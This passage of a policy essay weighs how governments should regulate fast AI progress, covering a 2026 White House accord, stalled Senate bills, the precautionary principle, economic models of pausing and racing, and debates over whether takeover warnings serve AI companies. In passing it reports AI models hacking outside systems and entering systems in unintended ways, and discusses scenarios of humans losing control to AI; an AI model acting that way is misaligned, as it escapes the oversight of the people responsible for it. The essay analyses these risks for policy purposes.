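It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the audit arrangements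 and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits of this kind, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question still needs an answer.

If the companies keep to these dates, minimum standards will be in place within seven months of the attack on Hugging Face. Even a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows only about fourfold in that time, so the Accord is fast enough to keep up with AI, at least in theory. It was quick partly because nobody had to decide what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

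### Did the warnings work?

The incidents clearly influenced the Accord, so governments do not always ignore warnings. The Accord's language about models entering systems in unintended ways closely matches what had gone wrong, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the Accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

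Congress also reacted, but it did not pass a law. In mid-September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes as a rare moment of agreement. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the morning of the Accord, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. The Senate could still pass bills on other subjects, including two of Warner's, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner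 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

The talks were failing before anyone signed the Accord, so it can't have caused them to stall. It may still make a law less likely, because opponents can now say that the companies are already dealing with the problem. The president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

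When a legislature can't agree, the executive can act instead, as the administration did after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. But the order of June 2026 rests on a voluntary review framework that the government still had not published three months later, when advocacy groups asked for its release in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Trump revoked President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, October 2023), less than 15 months after it was issued.

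The warnings of 2026 quickly led to promises, but so far they have not led to any binding American law. The promises could still become real constraints. If an auditor reported a serious fault in 2027 and a company delayed a valuable model because of it, that would be good evidence that they had. A worse incident might lead Congress to act, but advocates of precaution don't want to wait for one.

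Governments may also learn of warnings late. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Some of the warning time had passed before any official knew about those warnings.

### Leicht's dangerous period

Leicht accepts that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take years, but thinks those years will be the most dangerous time in AI policy. In Leicht's view, governments will then have the power to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence, who does, and how. They will also be more willing to take drastic measures than they are today, and some of those measures could be disastrous. Most people, by contrast, assume that a longer takeoff is safer because it leaves more time to make policy.

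Human-level AI would disrupt the institutions that have to make these decisions. It could take the jobs of many educated, politically influential people at once, which might lead to crackdowns on the technology or welfare promises that no state could keep. Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind, and some might attack a rival before its AI made it too strong. Officials who already struggle to understand the technology would find it even harder to keep up. Leicht expects so many "wake-up calls" on so many subjects that politicians won't be able to tell which ones matter, though some reformers are counting on one to prompt governments to act.

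He concludes that people should prepare institutions now. They should study how to soften AI's effects on employment, widen access to AI across countries and bring technical knowledge into government. He advises against working out detailed policies for superintelligence yet, because nobody knows enough about such systems and most proposals will miss the point.

Leicht's premises can also support the opposite advice. If politicians will make worse decisions during the upheaval, that is a reason to make the most important ones beforehand. Leicht answers that decisions made in ignorance may be just as bad. This is a strong objection to detailed rules about how to build a superintelligence, but a weaker one to giving an agency the staff and legal powers it would need later. His argument also depends on having those years, and he says it does not suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion.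 If METR's measurements at Anthropic are an early sign of one, much of the preparation he recommends would come too late.

### Agreeing on what the signs mean

Leicht compares the period to building a dam and cites the Vajont disaster in Italy as a case where engineers ignored early signs of danger. In October 1963, a mountainside slid into the reservoir and pushed a huge wave over the intact dam, killing about 2,000 people in the valley. The slope had been creeping for about three years. The engineers had measured its movement but misread the danger, thinking they could control the slope by raising and lowering the water.

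A gradual takeoff would provide more evidence than a fast one, but each new piece would look only slightly different from the last, so people could still explain each one away. In 2026, observers disagreed about whether misaligned agents or badly configured tests had caused some incidents. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map", even within their own parties. More incidents won't necessarily settle such a dispute, because each side can fit them into the explanation it already has.

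The way the government uses the term "super intelligence" makes agreement even harder. Federal agencies now apply it to every chatbot, so an official who needed to report that a company had built actual superintelligence would need a different term.

Outsiders also depend on insiders to interpret some of the evidence. At the December meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They may well be right, but the companies that made the discoveries have an interest in reassuring people.

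The time governments spend arguing about a warning reduces the time they have to act on it. If the first serious sign comes four years before the point of no return, and politicians spend two years disputing what it means and two more passing and enforcing a law, they have no time left.

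## The costs of acting early and of acting late

A government that can't count on enough warning has to decide before the evidence is clear. It might impose a costly rule against a danger that never existed, or it might wait and act too late. According to the rules premise, rules made in advance would reduce the risk at an acceptable cost. Testing that premise means comparing how much harm each mistake would do and how likely it is.

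### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have argued about this choice for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The weaker one, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that uncertainty about a serious or irreversible threat is not a reason for inaction. The 1998 Wingspread statement puts more emphasis on a duty to take measures. Strong versions also cover threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and they require people who create a risk to prove that it is acceptable, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains.

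The weak version allows a government to act on AI without proof, but it doesn't determine whether the government should act or how much it should spend. The strong version seems to clearly require the government to stop companies from building more capable systems until they can prove those systems are safe.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates risks, including doing nothing. A ban on advanced AI might delay a cancer drug or give the lead to a less careful country, and its supporters can't prove that it won't. The principle therefore forbids the ban as well as the AI. Its advice seems clear only to people who look at one set of risks.

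*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the principle as a rule that companies must research the risks of their own products. This avoids the paralysis, because only the company has to prove anything. But there is no accepted test for proving a frontier model safe, so for AI this burden of proof would work much like a ban.

Sunstein later proposed a narrower principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) recommends that they pay now to keep the option of preventing it later. For possible catastrophes, Sunstein recommends special precautions against the worst case. One of his reasons, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is that politicians tend to delay without justification when a precaution costs money now and its benefits are far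 in the future.

The narrower principle gives clearer guidance on AI because extinction, unlike a late product launch, is irreversible. But the death of a patient whom a new drug would have cured is also irreversible, and a dictatorship that grew out of the powers needed to enforce a ban might be too. The article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns that eliminating the worst case can impose high costs, give up possible "miracles" or create new risks that nobody can estimate. A ban on superintelligence could do all three, so a government would still have to weigh one danger against another.

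### An illustrative decision

This small model of the government's choice between adopting a rule now and waiting uses invented numbers. Suppose the danger is real with probability q = 0.1, and would then cause a loss of L = 100 if nobody acted. The rule would prevent half of that loss, but would itself cause a loss of c = 1 whether or not the danger was real. If the government waits and the danger is real, a clear warning comes in time with probability w. If the warning comes, the government adopts the same rule.

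Acting now costs 1 for the rule plus an expected loss of 5 (0.1 × 50), or 6 in total. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, waiting costs 51 with a timely warning and 100 without one. When the chance of a timely warning is one half, waiting therefore costs 7.55 on average, and acting now is better. In general, acting now is better when

q(1 − w)(0.5L) > c(1 − qw)

The left side is the loss the government would prevent by acting now but not by waiting. The right side is the extra amount it would expect to spend on the rule. With these numbers, acting now is better if w is below about 0.82. If the rule costs 3, the threshold falls to about 0.43. A government with an even chance of a timely warning should then wait, even though the danger is as likely as before.

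| Chance that the danger is real | If the rule costs 1, act now when w is below | If the rule costs 3, act now when w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.61 | Never |
| 10 per cent | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 20 per cent | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 50 per cent | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Takeoff speed affects w, the chance of a timely warning. Suppose w is 0.2 if takeoff lasts months and 0.9 if it lasts decades. If two people both put the danger at 10 per cent, the one who expects a fast takeoff should support a rule that costs 1, and the one who expects a gradual takeoff should oppose it. Someone who thinks the two speeds equally likely can use the average, 0.55, and should support the rule if it costs 1 but not if it costs 3.

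The dispute is therefore about the chance of a timely warning (w) and the cost of the rule (c) as much as the probability of danger (q). At Irving's estimate of 50 per cent for q, almost any of these rules is worth having unless a timely warning is nearly certain. For people who put q between about 5 and 20 per cent, w and c can easily change whether a rule is worth having. Even a gradual takeoff may not make w high, because politicians could spend the extra time arguing about the evidence.

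A government could also pay for a better warning. Suppose the main rule costs 3 and w is 0.5, so that acting now costs 8 and waiting costs 7.65. Suppose also that a law on testing and incident reports costs 0.2 and prevents no harm directly, but raises w to 0.8. Waiting would then cost 6.44, including the cost of the law, which is less than either original choice. Passing this law while waiting on the main rule is a simple case of Sunstein's option.

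The model assumes that the rule costs the same and works equally well whenever the government adopts it. If shutting AI down gets more expensive over time, as MIRI expects, that favours acting early, but legislators who wait may understand the technology better and write a better rule. The model also assumes that the rule reduces the danger, and a rule that increased it would be a mistake at any value of q.

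### Learning while the technology spreads

In the small model, the government learns from waiting only if a warning comes. In reality, years without a disaster are also evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) take this into account in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might be disastrous. They assume that the damage would grow with the technology's power and that some industries could not return to the old technology afterwards.

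In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology can't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance that one is coming. Because learning is so slow, adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

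Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly, because a faster-growing technology would also do more damage and a short delay matters little compared with the wealth that would eventually follow. Companies would adopt it too soon because they don't bear all of the damage. One remedy is to bar it from the most dangerous uses for some time and leave other uses unrestricted.

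Critics can reasonably reject some of these assumptions. Delay does little harm in this model partly because the model treats society as a single household that lives forever, whereas a cancer patient may not have 20 years to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. Because their model is about adoption, it gives little guidance on a system that could do harm while still in the laboratory.

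People learn about AI both by using it and by waiting, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) account for both in *Technology Speed Limits*. Scaling up a technology teaches people about it but may be impossible to undo, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. The paper considers a company that may know more than its regulator, and that either gains more than society if things go well or suffers less if they go badly.

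Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date and adjusts later caps as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes. Because the company is more eager to proceed than society is, it probably has found something worrying if it chooses to stay below the cap, and the regulator benefits without having to know what it found. The adaptive limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

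The proof supports adjusting the limit as evidence comes in rather than fixing it in advance, but it doesn't establish how strict the limit should be. It also assumes that the regulator can see how far a company has scaled up and can make it stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this before the break-ins of July 2026, which might lead a regulator using their method to tighten the limit.

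### Growth and medicine

The most obvious drawback of delay is that people would wait longer for whatever good AI can do. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculated how much risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year. In one example, he assumes that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up.

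How long people should use the AI depends on how much they value extra money once they are rich. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra money falls faster, as economists also commonly assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they shouldn't use it at all on either assumption.

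Medical advances change these results a great deal. With the more cautious preferences, Jones finds that people should accept a one-off extinction risk of about 2 to 5 per cent in return for faster growth alone, but 25 to 30 per cent if AI also halved the death rate. The difference arises because extra money matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

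These calculations compare using AI with never using it, and Jones notes that waiting until the risk is lower might be best. Delaying AI sacrifices much less of its benefit than banning it permanently. In his example, AI cuts the death rate from 1 per cent a year to half a per cent, so an extra half a per cent of the population would die during a year's delay. If we count only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point.

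In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. He estimates that nearly a billion people would die because of a decade's delay. That seems too high, because about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even an AI that prevented every death would save 600 or 700 million people in a decade, though a tenth of that number would still be an enormous loss.

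Barnett mainly argues against longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. They say that extinction would prevent so many future lives that even a tiny reduction in its probability outweighs saving billions of people today. Barnett replies that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the loss to count is the eight billion people now alive. Few voters would be reassured by the prospect of an AI civilisation, but there is a strong case for precaution even without counting future generations.

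*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that in most scenarios the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP each year on reducing the risk, even if the welfare of future generations is not counted. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and the spending does little to reduce it. The same reasoning could justify an expensive rule, but only if the rule reduces the risk.

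Some costs can begin before a rule exists. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35 per cent after an extension of product liability became possible. A government that threatens strict limits for years without deciding on them could lose useful inventions and gain no safety.

Lord Hunt and others hope to avoid most of these drawbacks by restricting only the most powerful models. In the comments on Barnett's essay, a reader suggested speeding up tools for biology, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, while slowing general-purpose AI. Barnett answered that medical progress depends on much more than medical research. For example, he said, more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they also needed an industry to produce liquid helium. He expects general-purpose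 agents to do the most good because they can do so many kinds of work, and he thinks this usefulness also makes them dangerous. If he is right, limits on the most capable systems would delay some cures, and advocates of those limits need to show that they would improve safety enough to justify the delay.

### What a delay has to achieve

Barnett argues that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process for AI. Titotal replied that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick, so Barnett's argument seems to support gradual progress rather than acceleration. Learning from an accident also requires that it leave people alive to fix the fault.

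Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much safety research can achieve during it. The economist Li Gan (2026) builds a model around this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control on the way. If the leading country stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up.

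In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than a year. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If all of a laboratory's chips went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research were only a little over half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would need all the chips for the full 30 months, and if it were any less productive, the regulator couldn't keep both promises.

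Gan proposes that the laboratory spend a year only on safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. Its stock of chips will have quadrupled by then, so development will need only an eighth of them instead of half, and the rest can continue the safety research. Even if that research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value from the first 30 months. If the research is as productive as assumed, a plan with seven and a half months of safety research would reduce the loss to 4.1 per cent.

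Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan inferred this from the AI Futures Project's judgement that strict oversight could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, so the results show what that judgement implies but can't confirm it. Gan also assumes that lessons from weak systems fully protect people from strong ones, which is the assumption Yudkowsky's dragon story is about. Gan finds that the plan becomes much harder to carry out if half of the knowledge doesn't transfer to strong systems.

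If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. In that case, one rule Gan tested, which sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Barnett's doubts are therefore a serious objection to a pause with no plan for using the time, but a weaker one to a pause that puts the spare chips into safety research, if early results show that the research works.

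### When a pause ends

Critics also worry that chips would pile up during a pause and let progress jump afterward. Under Gan's equations, if laboratories pause for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and then return half of their chips to development, the remaining work takes about 11 months instead of 18. The takeoff then ends only about five months later than it would have without the pause. The second half of the rise in capability, which contains most of the danger, takes about two months instead of three, so a government would have less time to react when it most needed it.

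Even so, this pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in Gan's scenario, without any contribution from safety research, because the laboratories wait while their systems are still fairly safe and then spend less time with dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about the thirteenth month raises the chance of catastrophe. The benefit of the early pause also depends on the assumption that moving faster does not make each step forward more dangerous. If it does, the early pause could increase the risk as well.

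A government could avoid the jump at the end of a pause by lifting the limits gradually. After Gan's year of safety research, for example, the laboratory may use only an eighth of its chips for development when it restarts. But politicians would then have to defend a limit after the pause had officially ended, with a huge stock of chips available and companies eager to use them. The danger of a jump is greatest if a pause simply expires or an international agreement collapses.

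### Rivals

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that get through the takeoff in 18 months. If they agreed on the pace best for all three, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 per cent instead of 75. A laboratory that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in this model because it sets no limit on speed.

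Each laboratory gets the full benefit of developing advanced AI first but bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company held back voluntarily, its rivals would therefore move ahead. This is a good objection to voluntary restraint by a single company, and a reason to prefer a law that binds them all.

A national law can't bind foreign laboratories. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months and thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the frontier stopped advancing. A country acting alone could therefore delay for roughly a year without losing its lead, far less than the 51 extra months of Gan's slower pace. A longer delay would require the rival's agreement or a willingness to lose the lead.

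Losing the lead to a rival country would be very bad for a country if alignment is easy, because the rival could then control the AI it built. If alignment is hard, neither country could control its AI, so people who think it is hard should worry more about the race happening at all than about losing it.

### Power in a few hands

Barnett points out that caution across a whole society requires coercion, and he prefers to presume that people should be free to innovate. He knows of no clear historical case in which general caution about a large change proved right, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. The British example shows that caution can do harm, but nobody at the time had reason to think that steam engines might kill everyone.

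The stronger objection to coercion concerns who would hold the power. To enforce a limit on AI, a government would have to monitor chips and data centres, and it could use the same powers to favour friendly companies or silence critics. Licensing only a few companies would also add to the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

Advocates can reply that a race without rules might concentrate power even more, in the winner's hands. Limits on the largest developers also restrict very few people directly, since hardly anyone else can afford to train a frontier model. Gan's paper on competition suggests instead that every laboratory publish its discoveries immediately, so that none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

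Legislators could also allow courts to review each decision, and could write the law so that the powers expire unless the legislature votes to renew them. An expiry date would protect people against a government that wanted to keep emergency powers indefinitely. But if the powers lapsed all at once, laboratories could start using all their idle chips that same day.

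## Whether the focus on takeover helps AI companies and crowds out other harms

Some critics object to the political effects of arguments about alignment and fast takeoff, whether or not the arguments are true. They make three claims, each of which could be true even if the others are false. The first is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. The second is that it helps AI companies by advertising their products and giving them a say in the rules. The third is that the language it uses to describe software misleads lawmakers.

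### Distraction

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023), known for "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, replied with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and said the letter ignored what companies were already doing, including exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do, and they wanted gig workers, artists and others already affected by AI to have a say.

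The charge soon spread beyond researchers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) splits the charge that talk of extinction helps AI companies and crowds out other harms into steps, and looks for evidence of each. Such talk would first have to increase investment in AI, let executives dominate the debate, turn the debate towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet. That would then have to leave less effort for present harms. The paper finds most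 of these steps unsupported. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers can check the California examples for themselves, but the examples show only that politicians still acted on present harms, and politicians might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT probably drew attention to every kind of AI risk, so concern about discrimination could have grown, but by less than concern about takeover. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a laboratory might put its effort into removing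 biased material from its training data and do little to prevent a takeover.

### What the survey experiments found

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this charge on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

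Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction distracts people from AI's other harms. They found no consistent sign that people who had just read about extinction worried less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than people who had read nothing. The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

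In the second experiment, however, participants who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they were testing. They found no such difference in the third experiment, which was larger, so the second result may have been due to chance.

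These experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. But participants could give both dangers a high score, whereas legislatures run short of time. A committee that spends its only free week on superintelligence can't also spend it on hiring software. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, a senior member of the Massachusetts House said legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills that the two chambers were then negotiating.

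Research money is also limited, and surveys of the public cannot show whether a foundation would have funded work on surveillance if it had not funded work on alignment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would need records of hearings, staff and grants from before and after 2023, and some way to estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

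Five headlines are also too few to represent years of news. Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, thinks that safety fears take over the conversation about once a year. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Sinha writes that these fears "completely hijacked" public debate and policy discussions in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the public resignation of a researcher at Anthropic. This is one observer's impression, though many people who followed the news that month would share it. But the attack on Hugging Face had already happened to a real company, so it is hard to argue that attention to it was a distraction from present harms.

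Some campaigners, such as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They say concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed this. If they are right, people who fear a takeover have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

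### Who gains from the warnings

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in favour of slowing AI down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it was not strong enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Karpf thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the race, and that Anthropic would revise them if they hindered the company.

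Karpf's best example is the plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can fine the banks. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one, and an evaluator who earned as much would probably depend on money from people with a stake in Anthropic. This is a strong argument against letting the industry supervise itself, but not against supervision in general. Karpf wants the government to enforce rules more aggressively.

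In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom". He points out that METR's assessment came just before a share sale that aimed to value Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. A warning that AI will soon outdo the best researchers is also a forecast of commercial value, since such a system would be worth a great deal to its owner.

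Salvaggio also has a technical objection. Agents that are copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks. If they improve themselves without fresh input, their work might degrade into noise, like the feedback from a microphone placed too close to its own speaker. Whether this objection is right depends on how AI research works, not on Anthropic's financial motives or the timing of a share sale.

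People with no product to sell also warn of takeover. MIRI's proposed ban would stop AI companies from making the most valuable thing they hope to make. Commercial interest can also lead a company to play down a danger, as tobacco companies did for decades. A speaker's interest matters most when outsiders can't check the evidence, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Legislators have good reason to discount such claims until someone independent has seen the evidence.

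### Which companies backed which rules

If companies promoted fear of takeover to get rules that suit them, we would expect them to support such rules when legislators propose them, but most of the industry has opposed them.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists Anthropic as a supporter and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. It lists three more as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reported at the time that OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke in favour of "responsible regulation" but did not endorse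 the bill outright.

The bill did not protect large companies from smaller competitors, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, a threshold legislators had raised from $100 million. A smaller company that trains an equally large model only has to publish a simpler report. A licensing system might still entrench the leading companies, but industry pressure seems to have weakened this law. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns.

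Anthropic (2025) said SB 53 would formalise practices it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by abandoning them. That fits Karpf's suspicion, because a rule hardly burdens a company that already follows it. But a company that sincerely believed in a safeguard would also adopt it and then ask for a law that bound everyone else. The company's response to rules that would burden it is a better test of its motives.

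A proposal in Massachusetts comes closer to that. In July 2026, the state Senate passed a provision that would make leading developers undergo independent reviews of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days and would make the findings public. The state could not use the reviews to halt development. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred the law in Illinois, which requires a yearly audit of whether companies follow their own safety rules. OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. That warning could be true even though delays would cost OpenAI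 money. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sided with OpenAI. As of early December, the House had not agreed to the provision, which will lapse if the two chambers don't pass it by 5 January.

Anthropic's own draft of a federal law, which leaked in October, counts against it. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that officials would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to them or to the outside evaluators. Those evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also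 override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. A rival proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also override state laws, but Hashim considers it much stronger overall.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as saying the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that does AI research.

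The episode supports Karpf's warning about letting companies write their own rules, but not the idea that companies spread fear of a takeover to win strict laws. The company best known for its warnings had drafted a fairly lenient law, and some of the draft's angriest critics feared a catastrophe themselves.

### Metaphors of rogue minds

Sinha mainly objects to the words used to describe AI. John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 largely to set a research proposal apart from cybernetics, a rival field, and in Sinha's view people have compared software with human minds ever since. When a chatbot invents a court case, companies call the error a "hallucination", as if the system normally perceived the truth and had briefly stopped. Sinha argues that the chatbot produces true and false statements in the same way. Like other critics, Sinha also objects that the word "rogue"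 misplaces blame, a complaint Gebru and colleagues had made in 2023.

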